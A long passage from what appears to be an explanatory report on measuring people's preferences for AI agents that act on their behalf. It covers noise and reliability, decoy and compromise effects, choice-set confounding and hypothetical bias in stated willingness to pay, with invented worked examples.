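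Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of around 0.1 or lower between different kinds of measure. Dividing 0.1 by 0.39 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.26, so noise explains some but far from all of the disagreement. That estimate is rough, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in that number. Frey and colleagues cite advice to correct only measures with reliabilities of at least 0.7. When they corrected their own data anyway, the gap between questionnaires and tasks remained.

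When a tester compares an agent with its owner, the agent's answers contain noise too. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews experiments in which trivial changes to a prompt changed a language model's answers. Relabelling two moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the model's apparent preferences. In other experiments, changing the format changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. These experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be steadier, but a tester can easily check an agent's consistency by asking it each question in several equivalent wordings.

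### When a choice and a price disagree

People can also seem inconsistent when researchers ask them about the same thing in two ways. Suppose someone chooses $14 for certain over a 50% chance of $30, but says the gamble is worth as much to them as a certain $16. That value implies that they should have gambled. Experiments since the early 1970s have found that people pick the safer option more often than their stated values imply. Some researchers conclude that people have no stable preference in such cases and construct one when asked.

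O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that noise alone could produce much of this pattern. In their model, each person has one fixed value for the gamble. When choosing, the person compares the sum on offer with that value plus a random error, and when stating a price, they report the value plus a different random error.

For example, suppose the gamble is really worth $12 to someone, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $4 in choices and $2 in stated prices. They choose a guaranteed $14 over the gamble 69% of the time, and state a price below $14 for the gamble 84% of the time. If the errors are independent, the choice and the price contradict each other 37% of the time, even though the person's preference doesn't change.

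A stable preference does limit the disagreement if the person's errors are as likely to be too high as too low, because both percentages must then be on the same side of 50%. For example, 69% and 84% meet this condition, but 69% and 30% would not. The same limit applies to a group if people's preferences are also spread symmetrically around the average and their errors are unrelated to their preferences.

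O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this test to 323 earlier experiments. The traditional test, which requires the two percentages to be equal, rejected stable preferences in 67% of them, but the new test did so in only 20%. In a second set of 424 experiments, the figures were 55% and 12%.

Passing the new test is weak evidence of stable preferences, because so many combinations pass. The second set of experiments allows a stricter check, because the same people made choices and stated prices. In some choices, the certain sum on offer was below the group's average price for the gamble but about equal to the person's own stated price. Some of these people will have stated a low price by mistake, so on average they like the gamble more than their price implies, and fewer than half should take the certain sum. They took it in 55% of 1,748 such choices. The preferences may have been unstable, or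 the model's assumption of symmetry may have been wrong. Stated prices were indeed lopsided, with a median $2.77 above the mean.

O'Donoghue and colleagues then assumed that preferences and errors both follow bell curves, and compared the average preference implied by choices with the average implied by prices. In 84 groups of experiments, the two differed significantly in 77% or 82%, depending on the method of estimation. Choices tended to be more cautious than stated prices when people compared a sure amount with a gamble that had two possible outcomes, but less cautious when the gamble had three. A developer therefore could not reconcile an owner's choices with their stated prices by adding a standard correction. Two conflicting answers from one owner also prove very little, because ordinary errors could have produced them.

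### Noise or a change of mind

Suppose the tenant on the noisy road says in January that a quiet street is worth £25 a month, and in June that it is worth £40. If both answers are imprecise reports of an unchanged preference, the agent should use the average, £32.50. If the tenant's preference changed because they began working nights in April, the agent should use £40 and ignore the January answer.

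Two waves of questions cannot settle which has happened, even with thousands of respondents. In the model that Bagaïni and colleagues use, the expected correlation between answers t years apart is

R × (1 − c + c × sᵗ).

Here R is the reliability, c is the share of the real differences between people that can change, and s is how much of that changeable part carries over from one year to the next. Two waves give only one correlation, which is not enough to find three unknowns. The table shows three invented cases that all give a one-year correlation of 0.60.

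| Explanation | R | c | s | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only noise | 0.6 | 0 | any value | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Some of each | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Only change | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Researchers could distinguish these three cases with a third wave, because noise lowers the correlation equally at any interval, whereas real change accumulates. In general, they need correlations over at least three different intervals to estimate all three unknowns. Bagaïni and colleagues had 74,264 correlations over many intervals, and found some change and considerable long-term stability. Asking again after a few days leaves little time for real change, but people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes the noise look smaller than it is.

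These correlations describe groups. For a single owner whose preference drifts gradually, the equivalent is the expected squared difference between two answers:

expected squared difference = 2 × error variance + drift variance per month × months between answers.

If the tenant's answers have random errors with a standard deviation of £5, and their true figure drifts with a variance of 9 per month, the expected squared difference between two answers is 59 after one month and 158 after a year. An agent with only the January and June answers has a single squared difference, 15² = 225, which could come from noise, drift or both. It would need many pairs of answers at different intervals to estimate the two parts, and a sudden change, such as a new job, would not fit the formula. Asking the tenant what has changed may be easier.

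The agent might also change its owner's preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that preferences and behaviour shape each other, so a recommender system that steers what people watch or buy can alter what they like. Their paper sets out a framework but contains no measurements, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is. It does suggest caution in interpreting greater consistency after an owner starts using an agent, since the owner's tastes may have settled or the agent may have stopped offering alternatives.

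### Errors in passive records

Someone who answers a question at least knows they are answering it, but a passive record can contain actions that its owner did not intend or did not take. Some of these errors repeat, and those that do can make a bad record look reliable.

**Accidental clicks** matter most when genuine interest is rare. Suppose a property app shows the tenant 1,000 flats, and they open the ten that interest them and accidentally open 1% of the others. The log will contain about 20 clicks, half of them accidental. If the accidents are random, they make the log less consistent from month to month, but a longer log will average them out. If they cluster on whatever appears beside the "back" button, they will recur every month, and the agent may mistake them for a preference.

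Shared devices produce a steadier error. If a couple share a tablet and one of them watches football on it every weekend, the January log will closely resemble the February log. The record would score high on a consistency test, although much of it describes somebody else. Shared shopping accounts and streaming profiles that children also use cause the same problem.

**Untracked devices** leave gaps that are seldom random. A person may look for flats on a work computer at lunchtime and on a phone in bed, with different things on their mind each time. A log from the work computer alone could show perfectly consistent choices and still miss everything the person does when tired. Missing choices bias an average in the way Meng's formula describes, and recording the same device for longer does not capture them.

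A log can also be accurate and consistent without measuring a preference. Bagaïni and colleagues note that their frequency measures reflect opportunity and addiction as well as appetite for risk. Owning a car, for instance, gives a person more opportunity to drive dangerously. Smoking was the most reliable behaviour in their data, but many people who smoke every day would like to stop.

Repeated measurement therefore detects only errors that vary from one occasion to the next. To find stable errors, a developer needs a second source of information. For example, the owner could list the devices they use and who else uses them, or mark which of last week's clicks they made themselves and intended.

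### Why retest consistency is not a ceiling

Normalised accuracy divides an agent's match rate by the person's test-retest consistency. The idea is sensible, since it would be unfair to expect an agent to predict random slips. But a score of 1 is not the maximum, because an agent can predict a person's answers better than the person's own earlier answers do.

Suppose a person picks A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, at random. Two of their answers match if both are A (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are B (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they match themselves 68% of the time. An agent that always picks A matches them 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80/0.68, or 1.18. An agent that picks A and B at random in the same 80/20 split matches them 68% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 1.

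The constant agent does better because its answers contain no noise, whereas the person's second answer is as noisy as their first. The ratio can reach 1.21 with two options and go higher with more. For example, someone who picks a favourite half the time and spreads the rest evenly over four alternatives gives the same answer twice 31% of the time. An agent that always names the favourite would match them 50% of the time, a ratio of 1.6.

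Correlations have the same problem. By the attenuation formula, an error-free prediction of people's true scores would correlate with their measured scores at the square root of the reliability. For a task with a retest correlation of 0.25, that is 0.5, twice the limit a tester would set by taking the retest correlation as the highest that any prediction could reach.

If the person's preferences are fixed and their slips are independent, we can work out where the real ceiling lies for questions with two options. If s is the rate at which the person repeats their answers, the best possible agent would match them at a rate between

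s and (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2.

A person who repeats 80 answers out of 100 might lean 89% to 11% on every question, in which case the best agent would match 89 answers. Or they might be certain about 60 questions and equally likely to give either answer on the other 40, in which case the best agent would match 80. Retest consistency is therefore the lowest value the ceiling could have. An agent that matches 60 answers has a normalised accuracy of 0.75, but its true share of the achievable accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 75%. Two rounds of answers can't narrow this range, though further rounds could.

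A real change of mind can also raise the score. Suppose the tester compares the agent with answers the person gave in the week it was built, then measures the person's consistency a month later. Any change during that month lowers the person's consistency but not the agent's match rate, so the ratio rises even though the agent has not improved.

A high ratio also doesn't prove that the agent knows anything about the individual. In a population where four in five people pick A 80% of the time and the rest pick B 80% of the time, everyone matches their own earlier choice 68% of the time. An agent that always picks A, whoever its owner is, matches the first group 80% of the time and the second 20%. That averages to 68% across the population, so its normalised accuracy is exactly 1. The average hides how badly the agent serves people who prefer B, for whom the ratio is 0.29.

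Testers can guard against this by reporting the ratio with the raw match rate and the score of an agent that always gives the most popular answer. They can also run the agent with a stranger's records instead of the owner's. If the agent scores nearly as well, it is relying on what most people have in common.

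## Choice experiments: how the situation changes the choice

In a retest, researchers ask people the same question again in the same form. In a choice experiment, they keep the main options the same and change something around them, such as a third option, how people give their answer or which box is already ticked. If choices then move in a predictable direction, random error doesn't fully explain the shift, and an agent can't remove that shift by averaging more records.

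### Decoys and compromises

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, had 153 business students choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Two numbers described each option. In their beer example, one six-pack costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. A third costs $1.80 and has a rating of 40. The third is clearly worse than the first, which has a higher rating at the same price, but not clearly worse than the second, which costs more. An option like the third is called a decoy, and the option that is clearly better than it is called its target.

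Adding a decoy raised the target's share of choices by 9.2 percentage points on average, although hardly anyone picked the decoy. This violates regularity, the rule that adding an option can't make people more likely to choose an existing one. Most statistical models of choice assume regularity, including the logit model from the burger example.

The effect was weaker when each student's choices with and without decoys were compared, which is the comparison that matters for an agent. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. They had picked the target 56% of the time with a decoy, and they picked it 53% of the time without one. They switched between target and competitor 109 times. Of those switches, 69 were in the direction expected from a decoy effect and 40 were in the other, so many were probably noise. Huber and colleagues suspect that some students repeated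 their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect.

People also tend to choose an option more often when it is the middle one, which is known as the compromise effect. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested this on 372 students. A $299 television received 23% of choices when it was not the middle option and 48% when it was. Across 11 such comparisons, the average gain was 17.5 percentage points.

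An extra option can affect people's choices even when it is unavailable. Half the students chose a flat six miles away over a smarter one eleven miles away. That share rose to 66% when the list also included a shabbier flat one mile away that nobody could rent. A record listing only the available flats would omit the one that changed the students' choices.

Simonson argues that people who are unsure what they prefer pick the option they can most easily justify. An option is easier to justify if it beats a decoy or is a compromise. In line with this, decoys had more influence on students who expected their class to evaluate their choices. The compromise effect was only 2.6 points larger in that group, which could easily be chance, so his explanation is better supported for decoys than for compromises.

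### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The conflict between people's choices and the prices they state can also be systematic. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

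The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students chose the safer bet in about half of the pairs. Later they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the risk. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Fewer people chose one bet but put a higher price on the other when they stated buying prices instead of selling prices. After choosing the safer bet, students asked more for the riskier one 83% of the time. In a different group, who stated the most they would pay, students who had chosen the safer bet offered more for the riskier one 51% of the time.

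The pattern also appeared when people played with their own money. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), the same researchers set up their game in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people played it to the end. When players chose the safer of two favourable bets, they priced the riskier one higher in 185 of 229 cases (81%).

That 81% is less striking than it looks, because players priced the riskier bet higher in 86% of all the favourable pairs. They would have "reversed" about that often even if their prices had nothing to do with their choices. It is more informative to compare how often they chose the riskier bet (53% of pairs) with how often they priced it higher (86%). Noise could explain part of this gap, as O'Donoghue and colleagues showed for similar experiments, because careless choices bring the first figure closer to 50%.

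In another of the 1971 results, across 49 pairs of bets, the difference in possible losses strongly predicted which bet students chose (a correlation of 0.82) but not which they priced higher. The ratio of the possible winnings predicted the prices (0.55) but not the choices (−0.03). Noise is a poor explanation for this pattern, and people seem to weigh different features when they choose than when they set a price. This is a problem for the tenant's agent, because a lease records a choice and the quiet-street scheme requires a price.

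### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. In an online experiment that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003, 42% of respondents agreed to be organ donors when the default was not to donate, and 82% agreed when the default was to donate. With no default, 79% agreed. The question was hypothetical and respondents could change the answer with a click, so effort can't explain much of the difference.

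Defaults make passive records hard to interpret. A log looks the same whether the person liked the default, took it as advice or never noticed it. If the quiet-street scheme enrolled every resident automatically at £30 a month, a year of payments from the tenant would be weak evidence that they valued quiet at £30 a month.

### Where decoys fail

The effect of a decoy depends heavily on how the options are shown. In one of the 38 studies in *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014), people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. When the odds appeared as numbers, adding a decoy raised the share choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. When the odds appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it.

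Decoys worked in four of the five studies that described everything in numbers alone, but in none of the 27 in which people could experience some feature directly or learned about it without numbers, for instance by tasting a drink or looking at a photograph of a view. In one of these 27, adding a watered-down grape drink reduced the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%, though that drop may have been due to chance. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) similarly reports reliable effects in only 11 of 91 attempts.

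Simonson replied that the effect appears only if people see that one option is clearly better than the decoy (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2014). This is a reasonable objection to studies in which some people may have liked the decoy. But it doesn't explain the result with the wheels, where almost nobody picked the decoy, so people apparently recognised it as inferior.

Numerals can't be essential to the attraction effect either. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022) point out in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* that animals show the effect, and that people show a smaller version when they judge the size of shapes. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a robust effect in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, but its strength varied with the order of the options and the use of numbers or graphics.

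Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure. *Where are the context effects?*, an analysis of 29,538 observations from 23 papers, found that adding a new option, either as a decoy or to make an existing option the compromise, reliably changes how the existing option does relative to its original rival. It has only a weak effect on the existing option's share of all choices, since the new option takes some of those.

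Evidence from real shops is scarce. In *Profiting from the Decoy Effect* (2020), Wu and Cosguner analysed sales at a large online diamond retailer. A diamond there acts as a decoy if another is at least as good in every respect and costs less. They estimate that shoppers noticed such pairs only 11% to 25% of the time, but that the better-value diamond sold faster when they did. These rates depend on their statistical model of the sales being right. Still, they fit the laboratory results fairly well, because a diamond listing is mostly weights, grades and prices. An agent's developer would have to measure the effect in the shops the owner uses, rather than assume that decoys always work or never do.

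### Disturbed or constructed

Some researchers think context effects occur because the situation distorts a preference people already have. Others think people often have no settled preference until somebody asks, and then construct one from whatever the situation makes easy to compare or justify.

Simonson's results favour construction, at least for students choosing between unnamed brands, because an audience shouldn't change how much someone likes a beer. The bets also favour construction, since different features determined the choices and the prices. But neither view has to hold for every choice. Someone with a peanut allergy will refuse peanut butter whatever else is on the shelf. A tenant who has never lived on a quiet street may have no existing preference that a decoy could change.

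An agent that only predicts its owner's choices must reproduce them with and without the decoy under either view. An agent that acts for its owner has to know which view is right. If the decoy distorts an existing preference, a faithful agent should ignore the decoy and choose what the owner would have chosen without it. If the owner constructs the preference, there is no underlying preference to recover, so the agent must respond to each menu as the owner would, adopt a rule about which menu counts, or help the owner form a preference first.

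If the agent reproduces its owner's response to decoys, sellers can steer it by adding one. If it ignores decoys, somebody has to decide which menu is neutral, because a list of two options is also a context. That decision requires another normative assumption, which the choice data can't supply.

### A shop that always shows a decoy

In an invented example, a person buys a week of mobile data every Monday. Plan A is 5 GB for £5 and plan B is 20 GB for £10. The shop also lists a decoy for plan B, plan C, which is 12 GB for £10. With all three plans listed, the person picks B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time. Without C, they would pick B only 40% of the time.

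The shop always lists C, so an agent trained on the shop's log learns that the person picks B 60% of the time. The agent then buys data for them on a site that sells only A and B, and still predicts 60%. The table shows what happens as the log grows, assuming that exactly 60% of the recorded purchases are of plan B.

| Weeks in the log | Agent's estimate for B | 95% margin around it | True figure without C |
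|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 39% to 81% | 40% |
| 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 57% to 63% | 40% |

The margin still includes the right answer for the new site after 20 weeks, but not after 100. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, the margin is very narrow, but the agent's figure is 20 points too high.

A test on held-out purchases from the same shop would not reveal the problem. An agent that always predicts B would be right 60% of the time on that test, which is the best possible score. On the new site, it would be right 40% of the time, while an agent that always predicts A would be right 60%.

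### Learning the effect from the log

Some models can learn context effects from ordinary choices. One is the context-dependent random utility model, or CDM, in which every option on the menu can raise or lower the appeal of every other. For the data plans, it comes down to

ln(probability of B / probability of A) = b + c,

where b is how B compares with A when they are the only options, and c is the extra push that plan C gives to B. Without C, the left side is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. With C, it is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. So b is −0.41 and c is 0.81.

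The shop's log shows only the sum of b and c, 0.41, which also fits a person who prefers B and ignores the decoy (b = 0.41, c = 0). To separate b from c, the model needs data from some weeks without C. If the shop had hidden C in 50 randomly chosen weeks out of 100, the agent could estimate the decoy's effect at 20 points, give or take 19. This estimate is imprecise, but even 1,000 weeks of the original log could not provide it. With 200 weeks with C and 200 without, the margin would fall to about 10 points.

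The log also has to record the options the person did not take. If the shop hid C half the time and saved only the purchases, B would appear to be chosen 50% of the time, which is wrong both for the menu with C and for the menu without it. Even a full record of what was on the screen may not be enough, because a decoy can't change the choice of a shopper who overlooks it, and the diamond study suggests that shoppers overlook most decoys.

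The amount of variation needed grows quickly with the number of plans. A CDM for 20 plans has 380 pushes to estimate, one for each ordered pair. A related model, the linear context logit, instead uses features such as price and data allowance, and lets the importance of each feature depend on the average features of the menu. With five features, it has only 30 numbers to estimate, but it can miss effects that don't follow that pattern.

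Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, use no fixed values, which fits the view that people construct their preferences. Their model stores past menus and which options were acceptable on each. Given a new menu, it gives most weight to the stored menus that have the most options in common with the new one. They show that differences in what people have previously seen and chosen could produce all the main context effects. But this method also needs variation, and the shop's log alone would supply only menus that included plan C.

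The agent must also read the new menu correctly. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an agent that may overlook options or recommend something that isn't on the list. They prove that all of its recommendations can match what a person wants even though its preferences differ from theirs. If the agent's misreadings are orderly enough, a tester can work out both its preferences and how it reads each option. Part of the method is to offer the agent menus with a single option, because an agent that answers "plan B" when only plan A is offered has misread the menu, whatever it prefers.

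### When the menu depends on the person

Different menus help only if they differ for reasons unrelated to what the person wants. Shops and recommender systems break this condition because they are designed to show people things they will like. In *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) call the resulting error choice-set confounding and illustrate it with an example of people choosing a pet.

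Suppose there are 400 cat people and 1,200 dog people. Cat people choose a dog 25% of the time, and dog people choose one 75% of the time. Nobody wants a fish, and seeing one on the menu doesn't change anyone's choice. Three-quarters of the cat people see a menu of cat and dog, while three-quarters of the dog people see a menu of cat, dog and fish.

| Menu | Cat people | Dog people | Choose a dog | Share |
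|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 300 | 300 | 75 + 225 = 300 | 50% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 100 | 900 | 25 + 675 = 700 | 70% |

In one example, people choose a pet from a menu, and the menu that includes a fish goes more often to dog people. Dogs are therefore 20 points more popular on that menu, as if the fish were a decoy. If everyone saw the same menu, 62.5% would choose a dog with or without the fish. A model that learned the false effect would predict well while the menus continued to go to the same kinds of people, and badly once they didn't. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that this kind of confounding can produce any pattern of choices, even if every person is perfectly consistent. Without information about the people choosing, nobody can distinguish it from a real context effect.

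They found likely cases in data that researchers often use to test models of context effects. In two surveys of how San Francisco residents travelled to work and to the shops, the CDM appeared to show strong context effects. Once the model included facts about each traveller, the effects were no longer statistically significant. The people who prepared the data worked out each traveller's menu from such facts. For example, they listed walking as an option only for trips under four miles, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household.

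One correction is to weight each record by one divided by the probability that this kind of person would see that menu. On the cat-and-dog menu, each cat person has a weight of 4/3 and each dog person 4. The weighted total is 1,000 dog choices out of 1,600, which is the correct 62.5%. The same correction also produces 62.5% on the longer menu.

When Tomlinson and colleagues applied this weighting to hotel searches on Expedia, high prices appeared to put people off much less than in the unweighted data. This is probably because Expedia had already selected hotels that suited the user, who then took the cheapest. An agent trained on the unweighted log might act as if its owner cared about little except price, and book a cheap hotel in the wrong part of town. Some context effects remained after the weighting, so confounding probably doesn't explain all of them.

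The weighting can't correct the agent in the data-plan example. The probability of seeing a menu without plan C was zero, so there are no records of choices from such a menu to weight. The weighting also requires knowing what determined the menu.

With a single owner, the comparison is between occasions instead of between people. A property site may show the tenant cheap flats in weeks when they are worried about money, and quiet ones after a bad night's sleep. If the site picks its listings from the tenant's recent searches, an agent with access to those searches could correct for this. Correcting for it is much harder if the tenant finds the flats by clicking around, because the agent would need to know why they clicked.

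## Comparing what people say with what they do

People may also choose differently when they don't have to live with the result. To measure this, economists ask some people what they would pay for something, make others actually pay, and divide the average stated payment by the average real one. A ratio of 1 means no hypothetical bias. The tenant on the noisy road, who says they would pay £60 a month for a quiet street but would actually pay £25, has a ratio of 2.4. Reviewers prefer ratios to differences because ratios let them compare studies of goods with very different prices, such as strawberries and hunting permits.

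### How large the bias is

In 2001 the economists List and Gallet reviewed 29 experimental studies and concluded that people overstate how much they value things by a factor of about 3. In 2005 Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a similar average of 2.60, but a median of only 1.35. A few extreme results pulled the average up, including one in which the stated value was 25 times the actual value.

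Later reviews show the same pattern. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) covered mosquito nets, conservation schemes and household goods, among other things. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) covered 87 studies, split almost evenly between private and public goods. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) excluded public goods.

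| Review | Evidence | Simple average | Median or pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies | about 3 | – |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | 2.60 | 1.35 (median) |
| Kanya and colleagues | 50 papers, 159 comparisons | 3.2 | 1.79 (pooled) |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 studies, 462 comparisons | 2.11 | 1.41 (median) |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, 115 comparisons | – | 1.21 (pooled) |

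Much of the disagreement comes from how the ratios were averaged. To get their pooled figure, Kanya and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of extreme results, and gave more weight to precise comparisons. Averaging the logarithms, even without the weighting, would lower the average for the four experiments above from 3.45 to 2.1.

The reviewers also included different experiments. Murphy and colleagues left out studies that measured stated and real values by different methods, because the change of method could itself create a gap. One study in List and Gallet's data used an open question for stated values and an auction for real ones. Two of its ratios were at least 17 times the average of the other ratios for selling prices.

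The type of good may affect the bias less than one would expect. Atozou and colleagues found almost the same median for private goods (1.41) as for public goods (1.39), and earlier reviews disagreed about which type had the larger bias. However, Schmidt and Bijmolt's low figure suggests that people are better at pricing ordinary products.

Studies agree more that the bias grows with the amount. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, a stated value of about $7 corresponds to a ratio of 1.84, and one of about $27 to a ratio of 2.59. Part of this pattern could be an artefact, since a study whose stated average is too high by chance will also have a high ratio. But Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more bias for more expensive products, and suggest that people answering a survey can ignore their budget.

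An agent can't correct its owner's answer by dividing it by one of these ratios. Depending on the review, the tenant's £60 would become anything from about £20 to £50. The ratios also describe groups, and in 86% of the comparisons that Atozou and colleagues collected, different people gave the stated and real values. Suppose ten people all say they would pay £20. If each pays £10, the ratio is 2, and halving every answer gives the right figure. If five pay £20 and five pay nothing, the ratio is still 2, but halving gives £10, which is wrong for all ten.

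### Large gambles and Swiss votes

People can misjudge how cautious they are, as well as their budgets. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, offered people ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning each lottery's higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about average winnings would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch to the risky one.

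Holt and Laury then multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. With prizes 90 times larger, 18 people chose the safe lottery an average of 5.3 times when the prizes were imaginary, the same as with small real prizes. When the large prizes were real, the average rose to 7.2.

In the seventh choice at that scale, the safe lottery was worth $169 on average and the risky one $245. Someone who made seven safe choices gave up $76 in expected winnings to avoid a 30% chance of getting only $9. An agent that had learned from the imaginary version would probably have chosen the risky lottery. That would be a serious failure for a proxy agent, the term *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses for an agent that is supposed to reproduce its user's attitude to risk.

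Critics pointed out that the participants had always faced the large real prizes after the other versions, so the order might have caused the difference. In a follow-up published in 2005, Holt and Laury gave each of four groups of students a single version. When the prizes were real, multiplying them by 20 raised the number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7. When they were imaginary, the number rose only from 5.6 to 5.7. Since small prizes produced almost the same result whether they were real or imaginary, a developer might reasonably rely on hypothetical answers about small bets, but not about someone's savings.

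Surveys sometimes predict real decisions well. From 1970 to 2003, many Swiss municipalities let citizens vote on which immigrants would be granted citizenship (MIT News). *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared how each applicant attribute affected these votes with how it affected survey respondents' judgments of hypothetical applicants. When respondents saw two applicants side by side, the estimated effects were within 2 percentage points of the real ones on average.

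This kind of test is easier to pass than a test of prices, because a survey can be wrong about overall levels but still right about differences. If respondents approve 70% of applicants from one country and 50% from another, while real voters approve 55% and 35%, the survey is 15 points too high for both countries but gets the 20-point difference right. Voters also don't have to pay for their decision. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* makes the related point that intentions may match behaviour more closely when the personal risk is low. The Swiss result is encouraging for an agent that has to rank flats by their features, but less so for one that has to name a rent. It also concerns average effects across many voters, so it doesn't show that each respondent would have voted as they answered.

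### How well the corrections work

Researchers can correct for overstatement in the question itself by reminding people of their budget, warning them that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay (a technique known as "cheap talk"), or telling them that their answers may influence a real decision. They can also ask people afterwards how certain they are, and count a yes as willingness to pay only if the person is confident.

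In the studies that Atozou and colleagues collected, the ratio averaged 1.42 (median 1.08) with a correction and 2.52 (median 1.58) without one. These figures come from different experiments, so the corrections may not explain the whole gap. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) accounted for other differences between 131 studies and still found that cheap talk, certainty questions and telling people that their answers have consequences all reduced the bias. In Murphy and colleagues' smaller data set, the benefit of corrections was statistically significant in one model but not in a slightly different one.

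A correction can give the right total for a group and still be wrong about many of its members. Suppose 60 out of 100 residents agree to a £30 scheme in a survey, but only 30 would actually pay. If 30 of the 60 are very certain, counting only those gives the correct total. But perhaps only 22 of them would pay, and the other eight payers are among the 30 who were less certain. An agent using the same rule would enrol eight people who don't want the scheme and leave out eight who do.

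Real incentives deal with the problem more directly. In a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, a person states the most they would pay for something, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the person must buy at that price. Otherwise they can't buy. If something is worth £25 to you and you say £60, you may have to buy it for £40. If you say £10, you may miss the chance to buy it for £20, so you do best by saying £25. Researchers can also work out the most a person would pay from their choices among products and use that figure in the lottery, which gives the person a reason to choose carefully.

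This only works if there is something to sell. Companies often need a price before the product exists, Schmidt and Bijmolt note, so they return to hypothetical questions. It is also unclear which form of hypothetical question is best. Many marketing researchers prefer to infer what people would pay from their choices among products, because asking directly makes people unusually conscious of price. Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias with this indirect method. But Penn and Hu found less bias in choice experiments, and so did Murphy and colleagues in a broader group of choice formats. A developer who asks an owner to pick between imaginary flats therefore can't assume that the answers will be more realistic than a stated price.

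### How hypothetical bias gets into an agent

An agent built only from records of real purchases can still be affected by hypothetical bias if it is tested against a survey. If the agent correctly estimates £25 from the tenant's rents and purchases, but the tenant said £60 in the survey, the tester will mark the agent as £35 too low and give full marks to a version that estimates £60. If the developer keeps whichever version scores better, the test will have introduced the bias.

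Statements also tend to fill gaps in a record. Suppose the tenant pays £30 a month for a gym and would pay no more than that, while the agent's only evidence about quiet is the £60 answer. If the budget covers only one, the agent will cancel the gym and join the quiet-street scheme. The tenant would rather have kept the gym, because quiet is really worth only £25 to them. The agent went wrong by comparing a real price with a hypothetical one. It could make the same mistake without asking a question if it found an email telling a friend "I'd pay anything to get rid of those vans" and took it literally.

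Some answers cannot be compared with a real choice. Suppose a council asks residents' agents what a park would be worth, and the park is never built. The tenant might say £50 a year, and the agent might predict that answer perfectly, but nobody can check whether the tenant would have paid. Kanya and colleagues note that public goods rarely have market prices, so researchers use simulated markets in which people really pay for something. House prices near existing parks give some indication of what people living nearby will pay, but not of what a park is worth to someone who likes the idea of having it and would never visit.

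The same limitation applies to choices between whole lives. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life and working conditions, among other things. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is good evidence that a model can learn what people in general say they prefer. But nobody can actually choose between two completed lives, and Abdel Haq and colleagues say their study can't establish whether a model can reveal a specific individual's preferences.

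### Behaviour that people disown

An agent can also match behaviour that its owner would rather not repeat. Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply or linger for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users wanted what this ranking showed them.

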